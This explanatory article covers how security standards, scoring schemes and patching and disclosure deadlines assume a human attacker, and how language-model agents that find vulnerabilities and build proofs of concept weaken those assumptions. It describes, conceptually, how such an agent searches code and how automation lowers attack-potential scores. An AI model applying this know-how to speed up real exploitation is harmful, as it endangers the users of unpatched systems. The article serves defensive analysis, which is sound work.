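# Security assumptions about attacker capability and automated vulnerability discovery

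## Vulnerabilities, attackers and what makes an attack hard

Computer security is the practice of stopping people from reading, changing or disabling information without permission from whoever controls it. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid, and an *exploit* is an input or program that uses one. Large programs contain many vulnerabilities, and nobody has a practical way to write large programs without them. A system's safety therefore depends partly on what attackers find and how long it takes them. Security engineers build estimates of this into standards, patching deadlines and access rules. The estimates come from decades of experience with human attackers, who have limited skill, time and patience.

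Engineers record such estimates in a *threat model*, a statement of who may attack a system, what they can do and what needs protection from them. A small clinic's threat model might list criminals who scan the internet for outdated servers and a receptionist who is curious about a neighbour's file. It would probably leave out foreign intelligence services and assume that no criminal would spend a month on one clinic. Some omissions are unavoidable because security is a negative requirement, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). To prove that a system prevents all unauthorised use, its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. A threat model limits the threats they must consider, and one common reason for excluding a threat is that the attack would take too much work.

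### The life of one flaw

In an invented example, the maintainers of a free document server, popular with clinics, add a preview feature in 2019. Each uploaded file begins with a header that gives the length of the document's title, and the new code copies that many characters into a block of memory with room for 64. A longer title overwrites neighbouring memory. No clinic uses titles that long, so the feature works and the flaw stays in the code for seven years. As Saltzer and Schroeder observed, errors that open an unwanted path go unnoticed in normal use because normal users do not try the path.

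In March 2026 a researcher reads the preview code and uploads a file with a title of 5,000 characters. The server crashes. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *proof of concept*, such as this file, from an exploit. A proof of concept shows that someone can reach or reproduce the bug, but not whether an attacker could do harm with it. To build the exploit, the attacker has to choose the overflowing characters so that the server runs the attacker's instructions instead of crashing, and get past any operating system protections. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also treats discovery and exploit development as separate capabilities, both of which a real attack needs. Defenders gain time while attackers have only one of them.

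The researcher reports the flaw privately. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the maintainer first and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, called the *embargo*. CERT/CC, a centre in the United States that coordinates such reports, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The embargo helps the defender only while nobody else knows of the flaw. If a criminal group found it in February, each day of the embargo is another day of attacks on clinics that have had no warning. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises measurements by Bilge and Dumitraş, who looked for such cases in data from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average, ranging from 19 days to 30 months.

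The maintainers take seven weeks to fix the flaw. *Talos* (2017), a study of stopgap protections for unpatched software, found that patches for the flaws it examined came about a month and a half after disclosure on average. Maintainers spend that time on triage, writing the patch and regression testing, which checks that the patch breaks nothing else. For one flaw in the file-transfer server ProFTPD, the developers made five attempts at a patch, the last 96 days after the first.

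When the fix is published, the flaw stops being a *zero-day*, a vulnerability without a public fix, and becomes an *n-day*, which is public but still present on every server whose owner has not installed the fix. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, also distinguishes the two by whether a fix is public. The "zero" refers to the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw, according to RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one, and a new line that rejects titles over 64 characters shows where the flaw is. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the patch a roadmap to the bug. They work for Anthropic, the AI company whose model they assess, and they write that a skilled researcher has historically needed days to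 weeks to turn a public fix into a working exploit.

Let *X* be the number of days from the release of the fix to a working exploit, and *I* the number of days from the release until the clinic installs the fix. If *I* is greater than *X*, the clinic is exposed for *I* − *X* days; otherwise the exploit arrives too late. With monthly maintenance (*I* = 30) and an exploit that takes two weeks (*X* = 14), the clinic is exposed for 16 days. If the exploit takes half a day, that rises to 29.5 days. Attackers who held the flaw as a zero-day have their exploit ready before the fix is released.

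Many owners install security patches late. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh called a system hardened when every security correction is in place, vulnerable when at least one is missing, and compromised once an attacker has succeeded. In their three case studies, systems often stayed vulnerable long after a fix existed. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, treats vulnerability lifetimes calculated from release dates as lower bounds because a flaw remains exploitable until the user installs the patch.

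Public records document little of this sequence. Among 3,758 catalogued vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a disclosure date for 98.1% and dated evidence of a patch for 15.7%. They could not find when the vendor was told about any of them. Open data therefore cannot show how much time vendors had to work on these flaws before public disclosure, or whether they had any.

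### How people and programs find flaws

The researcher in the story found the preview flaw by reading. Three older families of tools automate parts of that work, and the flaw is a fair test of each.

*Static analysis* examines a program's code without running it. A typical analyser marks where outside data enters (here the uploaded header) and which operations are dangerous with unchecked data (here the copy into 64 characters of space), then follows the data from one to the other. If it finds no length check along the way, it prints a warning. No algorithm can correctly decide whether every possible program has such a flaw, so analysers warn about some safe code, miss some flawed code, or do both. People write the rules about which data and operations matter and review the warnings, and a large program can produce thousands of them.

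*Fuzzing* means running a program on very many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. Many modern fuzzers randomly alter valid files, record which parts of the code each variant reaches, and keep the variants that reach new code to alter further. One variant with a large length value is enough to crash the preview feature, and checking tools such as AddressSanitizer catch many overflows too small to cause a crash. Random alteration works badly when a program requires an exact value, since guessing a particular four-byte constant takes about 4.3 billion tries on average. Someone usually has to write the harness, the small program that feeds inputs to the code under test, and someone has to sort the crashes. Fuzzing also misses most logic flaws. A login page that lets a visitor in without a password does not crash, and, as Carlini and colleagues explain, the program never takes a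 forbidden step that a fuzzer could easily recognise.

*Symbolic execution* replaces the input with unknowns and works out the conditions they must meet for the program to follow each route. For the preview code, the route to the overflow requires a file of the right type and a title length *n* > 64. A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy these conditions, then produces a concrete file, including any four-byte constant that a fuzzer would have missed. But a program can have too many routes to examine. Thirty independent yes-or-no branches give 2³⁰ routes, more than a billion, and loops add more. People therefore choose which part of the program to examine, limit the loops, and write simplified stand-ins for the operating system and the network.

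A language-model *agent*, a model with tools that plans and carries out a task over many steps, can take over much of the work that these tools leave to people. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, suggests where flaws might be, and runs the program to test each idea, using a debugger or adding diagnostic code where that helps. It then either reports a bug with a proof of concept or states that it found nothing. Before the search, the model ranks the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs, and separate copies then work on separate files, the most promising first. A final copy judges whether each reported bug is real and worth attention.

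The agent can also infer what code is meant to do from its names, comments and documentation. It can work out, for example, that a login function should admit only authorised users, and report a bypass even though it causes no crash. Carlini and colleagues say their model does this reliably, but it is their employer's product. They concede that they have no check for logic flaws comparable to the crash detector, which is nearly perfect for memory errors. They also still use paid professional reviewers to confirm reports before maintainers see them.

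### Friction and hard barriers

Other protections may still stop an attacker who has found a flaw. *Friction* is protection that makes an attack slow or tedious but not impossible. A *hard barrier* holds no matter how long the attacker tries, if its stated premises are true.

Saltzer and Schroeder used a short password, which is a form of friction, to explain the *work factor*, the effort needed to get round a mechanism. They told designers to compare it with the resources of a potential attacker. Four letters allow 26⁴ = 456,976 passwords. Someone who types one every five seconds at a terminal needs 26 days of nonstop typing to try them all, so the password might be adequate against that person. A computer that tries a million a second can try the same list in under half a second.

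The descriptor register in the same paper is an example of a hard barrier. This piece of hardware holds a starting address and a length, and it blocks every request a program makes for memory outside that range, no matter how many times the program tries. This protection assumes that only the supervisor, the trusted program in charge of the machine, can load the register, and that the supervisor does its job correctly.

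The work factor of such a mechanism cannot be calculated by counting possibilities, as it can for passwords, because systematic attack may be logically impossible. An attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or search for an error in the implementation, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long either would take. They listed the work factor among principles that apply only imperfectly to computers. A system's safety can therefore depend heavily on how much effort a search would take, which nobody has measured.

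The line between friction and hard barriers is open to dispute. Carlini and colleagues expect friction to lose much of its value against attackers who use language models, because the models get through tedious steps quickly, and they expect hard barriers to keep their value. They count KASLR (kernel address space layout randomisation) as a hard barrier. It loads the core of the operating system at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what lies where. But Carlini and colleagues also describe attacks that use a second flaw to read memory and find the location. KASLR is therefore a hard barrier only if no address leaks, and works as friction if leaks exist but are laborious to find.

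Cryptographers assume a much stronger attacker, one with full knowledge of the method and endless patience, and limit only the amount of computation. A common formal definition considers every attacker whose running time is bounded by a polynomial in the security parameter *n* (roughly, the key length). The scheme is secure if, for each such attacker and every positive polynomial *p*, the attacker's advantage over blind guessing is below 1/*p*(*n*) for all large enough *n*. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tested a trillion of them each second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, so persistence gains the attacker almost nothing. The guarantee assumes that the mathematics contains no shortcut and that the software, which can have flaws like any other program, carries out the method correctly.

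### Five assumptions about the attacker

Outside cryptography, most threat models describe the attacker as a person or a small team. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout went further at a 2026 roundtable, saying that everything ever built in cybersecurity is "predicated on the attacker being human", as TechInformed reported. Forescout sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the claim, and cryptography is a clear exception to it. The claim is more accurate for patching schedules, disclosure periods and access rules, which rely on five assumptions.

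1. Expertise is scarce. Few people can turn a memory error into a dependable exploit, so a clinic can expect never to meet one of them. Security standards express this scarcity in attack-potential scores. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, in Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), argue that AI can turn rare expertise into a commodity.

2. Finding flaws is expensive. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) cites earlier work that put the effort at 14 days per vulnerability, a second-hand figure that must hide wide differences between a hobby project and a web browser. Testing also meets diminishing returns in large systems once the obvious bugs are gone, according to an argument that *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* takes from Brady and colleagues. The expense protects a system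 only if attackers bear it too, and a defender who wants to prevent every break-in has to work much harder than an attacker who needs one.

3. Turning a fix into an exploit takes days or weeks. Monthly maintenance makes sense on this condition, and the essay in Schneier on Security describes time to patch as something the field has long taken for granted. The margin was already thin before the newest models. Charrier and Weiner, whom Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, tracked 138 vulnerabilities that became public in 2023 and that attackers used, and reported an average time to exploit of five days. Their sample leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, so it describes the fast end of the range.

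4. Two parties rarely find the same flaw. If a program has very many flaws and each searcher finds a few, the overlap is small. An embargo is then fairly safe, and a government that keeps a zero-day for its own use leaves its citizens little worse off. Searchers who run the same model over the same code may overlap far more: Carlini and colleagues give each copy a different file partly to avoid finding one bug hundreds of times.

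5. Nobody tries every combination of small permissions. A *permission combination* is a set of permissions, each allowed by policy, that together give access the policy meant to deny. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there was any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. One has to check whether he has access, then whether he may change who has access, then whether he may change who may change that, and so on. Forty permissions form 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three and more than a trillion groups in all. An administrator who approves permissions singly makes 40 decisions, and a human intruder tries the few combinations that look promising. A program can test every pair and every group of three.

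## How security standards describe the attacker

The Common Criteria is an international framework for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. A company that wants a certificate decides how strong an attacker its product should withstand. A laboratory then searches for attacks and gives each one an *attack potential*, a score for the effort it takes. The scoring rules are in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), with later corrections in its *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025).

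Other standards rate the attacker's capability in words. Rules on patching and disclosure mostly don't mention the attacker, but setting a deadline of 14 or 90 days requires an assumption about how fast attackers work.

### The Common Criteria calculation

The evaluator picks one grade for each of five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Grades and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
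| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (the attack cannot succeed) |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time is the total time taken to notice that a flaw may exist, develop the attack and carry it out. In the expertise ratings, a proficient person knows how products of this type behave, and an expert also understands the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and the techniques for devising new attacks. Several proficient people still count as proficient, and "multiple experts" applies only when separate steps of the attack call for experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

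Knowledge means information about this particular product. Anyone can find public information on the internet. The developer shares restricted information with partners under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps sensitive information within named teams, and lets only a few individuals see critical information.

The window of opportunity measures the attacker's access to the product. Easy access means less than a day with the product and fewer than ten copies of it. Moderate access means less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and difficult access means anything beyond that. Access is unlimited if the attacker runs no risk of detection and can get as many copies as the attack needs. A grade of "none" means the attack is not possible, for example when a key changes every week and the attack takes two weeks.

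Standard equipment includes debuggers and simple scripts that anyone can download. Specialised equipment takes some effort to get. Common Criteria's examples include power-analysis tools and hundreds of PCs linked across the internet. Bespoke equipment is specially made, very expensive or available only to certain people.

The total falls into one of five bands.

| Score | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still hold |
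|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |

AVA_VAN is the framework's code for vulnerability analysis. At levels 1 and 2 a product must resist attackers with Basic potential, at level 3 Enhanced-Basic, at level 4 Moderate and at level 5 High. A product fails if even one successful attack scores in or below the band it must resist. In one of the methodology's examples, a product that claims level 5 fails because it is broken by an attack worth 21 points, which is in the High band.

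An attack above the required band does not change the verdict and is classed as a *residual vulnerability*. According to FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, a guide from the Swedish certification body, evaluators need to report only the residual vulnerabilities one band up, because they will typically not have recognised harder attacks as possible. For example, a level 2 evaluation need not report attacks that require Moderate potential or more. If one of those attacks later becomes easier, the certification record may not mention it.

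Smartcard laboratories use different point thresholds from the general methodology. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips, compares the two schemes. Under the smartcard scheme, a card gets no rating if an attack on it scores below 16 points, the Basic band runs from 16 to 20, and High starts at 31. The smartcard scheme also scores the *identification* of an attack separately from its *exploitation*, while the general methodology combines them. Separate scores are useful for judging automation because an attack can take months to find and minutes to repeat. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, adapts the calculation to another class of hardware.

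### The same exploit, scored twice

Suppose someone with an ordinary account on a computer exploits a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, to take full control. This is *privilege escalation*, in which an attacker gains more rights on a system than its owner granted. Suppose also that an expert working by hand needs two months to produce the exploit, while a proficient user who starts an automated search has it in under a week.

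| Factor | Expert by hand | Proficient user, automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months: 7 | Under a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 14 (Moderate) | 5 (Basic) |

Both columns describe the same flaw in the same code, but an operating system certified at level 3 keeps its certificate if the right score is 14 and fails at every level if it is 5.

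Six of the nine lost points come from time and three from expertise. Either change alone would take the score below the Moderate band. An expert who finished within a week would score 8, and a proficient person who took two months would score 11. Small changes could already lower the Moderate rating, because 14 is the lowest score in the band. The score would fall to 13 if an evaluator judged access to be unlimited instead of easy, and to 11 if an expert needed one month instead of two.

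Much of the table calls for judgement. Evaluators often estimate how long an attack would take without carrying it out in full. Whether they rate the required expertise as proficient or expert depends on how they imagine the attack, and they may choose a value between two grades in borderline cases. Public information about an open-source kernel is the least debatable entry in the example. Common Criteria says that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

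The methodology's own worked example contains two discrepancies. A terminal requires a numeric password of at least four digits, all different, and disallows sequences such as 7654. In the worst case the password has four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. The terminal accepts five guesses every five minutes, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. The example assumes a layman with easy access and standard equipment and gives the attack a total of 1, but the table assigns one point for a time of under a week and another for easy access, which makes 2. The example also places the result below Basic, although the Basic band starts at 0. Neither discrepancy affects the conclusion that the password is weak, but a one-point difference could decide the kernel case.

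Automation would not lower the part of the terminal's score that comes from the 42 hours. The limit on guesses sets that time, so a faster or more patient attacker has to wait just as long. Automation can shorten the time an attacker spends reading code or trying ideas, but not the delays that the defender's system imposes.

### Whether expertise belongs to the person or the tool

The automated search scored 5 because the evaluator rated the user's skill and treated the tool as standard equipment. One could object that the work still takes expert skill, which is now built into the tool.

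The methodology mainly grades the person carrying out the attack. It defines each grade of expertise by what people know, and it assumes that weak attackers will get little out of advanced equipment, except for freely distributed attack tools that other people have built and that take little expertise to use. A layman who downloads such a tool is still graded as a layman, even if an expert spent a year writing it. The methodology also treats time, expertise and equipment as partial substitutes for one another, and evaluators should consider the less expensive combination when they rate exploitation.

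If the model counts as equipment, its grade depends on who can get it. A model that anyone can rent or download looks like standard equipment, and the total stays at 5. A large fleet of rented machines resembles the hundreds of linked PCs in the specialised grade, which brings the total to 9, still Basic. A model that only selected organisations may use resembles bespoke equipment, whose distribution is also restricted. That adds 7 points and brings the total to 12, which is Enhanced-Basic. The score would fall back to 5 once a comparable model became freely available, even though the certified product had not changed.

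Even if an evaluator grades the tool as an expert, the attack stays in the Basic band, with a total of 8 for expert skill, under a week and standard equipment. Grading the skill as expert and the equipment as bespoke raises the total to 15 and returns the attack to the Moderate band, but it counts the same scarce resource twice. The expertise factor is meant to measure how few people could carry out the attack. If thousands of people can rent the skill, grading the person who rents it is more useful.

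Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, which develops such models, reason similarly in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They describe time, expertise and tools as barriers that have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups, and they see the main risk as AI making the demanding stages of an attack easy. To measure this, they propose comparing how long a task takes with and without AI, how often it succeeds, and how much expertise the user still needs. They would infer that expertise from signs such as the complexity of the prompts.

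The Common Criteria table has no factor for success rate. If an automated search finds a working exploit in one run out of fifty, the evaluator has to decide whether elapsed time includes the other 49. Running all fifty at once takes about as long as a single run but involves fifty times the work. The methodology leaves unlikely chance events out of the basic calculation but lets evaluators use them to justify a different rating. The table also has no separate factor for money, except where equipment is very expensive, so searches costing $50 and $20,000 can get the same score.

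Evaluators can revisit old scores, at least for products assembled from certified components. They may normally skip flaws that were public when a laboratory first evaluated the component, but they must look again if it is apparent that the attack potential needed to exploit them has fallen significantly. Common Criteria mentions new technology as a possible cause. The rule applies only when somebody submits the assembled product for evaluation.

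### Cars, factories and risk scales

Car makers use nearly the same table. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, includes it in an annex as one of several ways to rate an attack. The standard keeps the five factors but calls knowledge of the product "knowledge of the item or component". A modelling tool from No Magic includes a table with the same columns. The ratings run in the opposite direction, with more points giving a lower rating, because engineers rate how feasible an attack is. A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

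The vehicle table has fewer steps for time and gives 17 points to anything over one month and up to six months. The expert's two-month exploit would score 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 24, which is low feasibility. The automated version would again score 5, which is high feasibility. Manufacturers combine feasibility with the possible harm to decide which risks to treat, and cars stay on the road for many years after that assessment. The change of attacker could turn a risk they had accepted into one they must reduce.

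For factories, power stations and waterworks, engineers use IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems. Its four security levels describe attackers in words:

- Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations.
- Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation.
- Level 3 covers sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation.
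- Level 4 covers sophisticated means and the same specific skills, with extended resources and high motivation.

The plant's owner sets a target level for each zone, which determines the controls. Starting at level 3, for example, people who connect from an untrusted network must use multifactor authentication. In the level descriptions, skill, resources and motivation rise together, as they usually have among human attackers. Someone with generic skills and little motivation who uses an AI model to supply knowledge of industrial protocols would have level 3 skills but otherwise match level 2. IEC 62443 has no rule for rating such an attacker. A cautious owner would plan for level 3, but many owners who chose level 2 did so because attackers with specific skills seemed unlikely to target their sites.

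NIST SP 800-30, a guide to risk assessment from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rates an adversary's capability on a five-step scale that combines expertise, resources and opportunities. An adversary with low capability can support one successful attack, and an adversary with moderate capability can support several. At the high level the attacks are also coordinated, and at the very high level they are also continuous. Separate scales cover the adversary's intent and targeting. A person with little expertise who runs many AI agents at once might manage coordinated and continuous attacks. That person would rate at the bottom of the capability scale by expertise and at the top by output, and the assessor would have to decide which matters more.

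The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades flaws on a scale from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains it and tells scorers to assume an attacker who already knows the target well. CVSS is therefore less tied to a human attacker than the other scales. Its *Attack Complexity* metric is either low or high. In version 3.1, it is high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, such as winning a race between two processes or first collecting details about the target. In version 4.0, from 2023, it is high if the attacker must bypass a protection such as address randomisation or obtain a secret specific to the target. A separate metric, *Attack Requirements*, now covers conditions in the deployment.

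Attack Complexity can still lower a score too much when an attack is merely tedious. In CVSS 3.1, a flaw that lets an outsider read confidential data over the network without logging in or tricking a user scores 7.5 if complexity is low and 5.9 if it is high. The lower score is reasonable if the extra preparation deters attackers or often fails. But if a program can repeat the preparation until it works, the flaw is nearly as dangerous as one that scores 7.5. Some patching rules start at a score of 7, so this metric alone can determine whether a deadline applies.

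### Deadlines for installing fixes

Cyber Essentials, the British government's certification scheme for basic security, has such a threshold. Organisations must install an update within 14 days of its release if the vendor calls the flaw critical or high risk, if its CVSS version 3 score is 7 or above, or if the vendor gives no information about severity. A revision in April 2025 extended the rule from patches to all "vulnerability fixes", including configuration changes and scripts that a vendor recommends. IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government, announced that organisations that miss the limit would automatically fail the assessment from April 2026. The limit stayed at 14 days, so an organisation can meet the rule and still be exposed for 13.5 days if an exploit appears half a day after the fix.

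In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding directives that set deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix security flaws. *CISA BOD 26-04 Accelerates Federal Patching*, an article by the security vendor Bright Defense, dates the two directives that preceded BOD 26-04. For internet-accessible systems, Directive 19-02 of April 2019 gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. Directive 22-01 of November 2021 created the catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities and generally allowed two weeks to fix recent flaws in it and six months for older ones. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

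On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer work on the rest. Agencies now sort flaws by whether the system is exposed, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether success gives them full control. They have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, as Smith (2026) explains in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* reports that other combinations allow 14 or 60 days, that the lowest-risk flaws can wait until the next scheduled upgrade, and that the new directive revokes the two older ones. Agencies have 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026.

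According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA called the directive part of its response to the current threat landscape and pointed to the number of flaws that AI helps people find and the shrinking time available to fix them. *SoK* found no noticeable change so far in the time from disclosure to attack, so the directive is more a preparation for faster attackers than a response to any seen in the public data.

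The automation criterion changes which flaws count as urgent. Under the 2021 rules, an agency asked whether anyone was exploiting the flaw. It now also asks whether an attacker could repeat the exploit without a person guiding each attempt. Agents that take over steps people used to perform could make that true of more flaws. Bright Defense notes that in designated high-risk cases, agencies must also look for signs that attackers got in before the fix. An agency can therefore no longer assume that it acted in time because it met its three-day deadline.

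Smaller organisations may be unable to patch within three days. Testing takes time, some systems cannot stop during working hours, and a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. CISA's acting director encouraged organisations outside the federal government to adopt similar policies, but the directive does not bind them.

### Deadlines for publishing flaws

*SoK* says the common 90-day embargo "presumes that discovery is scarce". A low rate of rediscovery supported that presumption when people did most of the searching for vulnerabilities.

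Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, did much to make 90 days the usual disclosure deadline. Since 2021, if the vendor delivers a fix within the 90 days, the team has usually waited another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install it. In July 2025, it kept the 90-day deadline but began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product the flaw affects, when it sent the report and when the 90 days end. The announcement leaves out technical details and is meant for companies further down the supply chain, which often learn of a fix late.

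OpenAI moved away from fixed disclosure periods in June 2025. Its policy for flaws that its staff and systems find in other people's software left the timetable open by default. OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which maintainers might need longer to fix. Maintainers with many reports to handle may also need more time, but waiting is riskier when attackers become more likely to find the same flaw.

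The Linux kernel's maintainers gave more weight to rediscovery. *Security bugs*, in the kernel documentation, now tells anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public because, in the security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs simultaneously, often on the same day. Reporters may mention that they have a reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, but should share it only if a maintainer asks for it privately. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, wrote the text, which arrived with Linux 7.1 according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

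Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, had proposed a blunt version in an email of 6 May 2026, under which any "security" bug found by AI would be public. *Documentation* (Peisach, 2026) reproduces the email from the kernel mailing list. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* describes the problem behind the proposal. Bug reporters could not see what others had already sent to the private list, so maintainers spent their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier.

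The change adds AI-based tools to an existing exception. An older version of the Linux kernel documentation already let reporters go straight to a public list if a bug was trivial to discover, for example with a widely available scanning tool that anyone could run again. For bugs that are not public, the maintainers may hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to allow for testing and coordinated release; they had never promised 90 days of secrecy.

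The rule's benefit to users' safety is less certain than its benefit to maintainers. The security team describes its experience but doesn't publish counts, so outsiders cannot tell what share of AI-assisted findings were also found by someone else. If only one researcher had found a bug, posting it to the list reveals it to every attacker who reads the list, possibly before a fix exists. Withholding the reproducer helps, but an attacker with a similar tool might rebuild it from the description. But if several researchers found a bug within a day, an attacker could have found it too, and secrecy would mostly have kept users and other developers uninformed.

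### Standards with a stronger attacker

Some parts of security, such as cryptography, never relied on the attacker being human-like, so their practitioners can fairly say that automation doesn't change their assumptions. The Common Criteria treats cryptography separately. Evaluators check that a product implements its cryptographic algorithms correctly. They leave weaknesses in the algorithms themselves out of the vulnerability analysis, so they don't assign points for the months a mathematician might need to break one.

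Formal verification takes a similar approach to software. Developers state in mathematical language what a system must never do, describe the system in the same language, and prove that the description satisfies the statement. For products evaluated this way, the October 2025 corrections require the evaluator to rerun the developer's proof and obtain identical results. A well-known example outside the framework is seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2009 its developers published a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. An attacker who searches those lines for a year gains nothing if the specification requires the right behavior and the hardware and unverified parts of the system work as assumed in the proof.

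Proofs of this kind take a lot of work, and most certified products have none for their code. Developers may prove properties of a formal model and then link the model to the finished product with less rigorous arguments. For whatever the proof leaves out, evaluators go back to estimating how long an attack would take.

*Zero trust* is a way of designing networks that gives no device or user automatic trust for being inside the organisation. NIST SP 800-207, the US government's reference description, tells planners to assume that an attacker is already present, which practitioners call "assume breach". The system then checks each access request against the user's identity, the state of the device and the organisation's policy. Planners therefore can't rely on attackers being outside the network, but the standard includes no figure for how quickly attackers move. If a stolen account keeps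 working until an analyst notices something odd and disables it, the damage depends on what the attacker can do before then. Because the system checks each request separately, it can also miss risky combinations of permissions.

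## Models of the cost and rediscovery of vulnerabilities

Attack-potential scores depend on how long it takes to find a flaw, and disclosure deadlines depend on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Researchers have modelled both for decades, using data from human testers and fuzzers. The models mostly predict that cheaper search will turn up fewer new flaws than the fall in price suggests, and many more flaws that somebody has already found.

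### Why flaws get harder to find

If a bug makes one input in a thousand fail, the chance that *t* random tests all miss it is about exp(−*t*/1,000), which is 37% after 1,000 tests and 0.005% after 10,000. A program with only this bug soon becomes reliable, but large programs improve far more slowly. Adams found in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems that the chance of failure on the next test fell only in proportion to 1/*t*.

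Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) showed in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* how both can be true. Let *N* be the number of bugs left after *t* tests and *E* the chance that the next test fails. If testers fix every bug they find, *N* falls by *E* with each test. They derive an upper limit of *k*/*t* for *E*, where *k* is a constant smaller than the original number of bugs, *N*₀. In a large program, *E* stays close to that limit once the tests far outnumber the original bugs. Summing *k*/*t* over the tests gives *N* ≈ *N*₀ − *k* ln *t*.

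The decline is slow because some bugs are much rarer than others. Early tests remove the bugs that affect many inputs. The remaining bugs are spread evenly across orders of magnitude of rarity, so about as many affect between one in a million and one in ten million inputs as affect between one in ten million and one in a hundred million.

After 10,000 tests, a hypothetical program with 1,000 bugs and *k* = 50 fails one test in 200. Another 90,000 tests remove about 115 bugs and lower the failure rate to one test in 2,000. Removing another 115 takes 900,000 more tests.

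The formula assumes random tests, but real testers concentrate on the features and inputs they know. Bugs outside that area all survive. Brady and colleagues prove that testing removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with passing the tests, which they compare to Murphy's law. An attacker is in the same position as a new tester. In Brady and colleagues' own experience of software development, a new tester often quickly finds important bugs in a program that the previous team had finished with.

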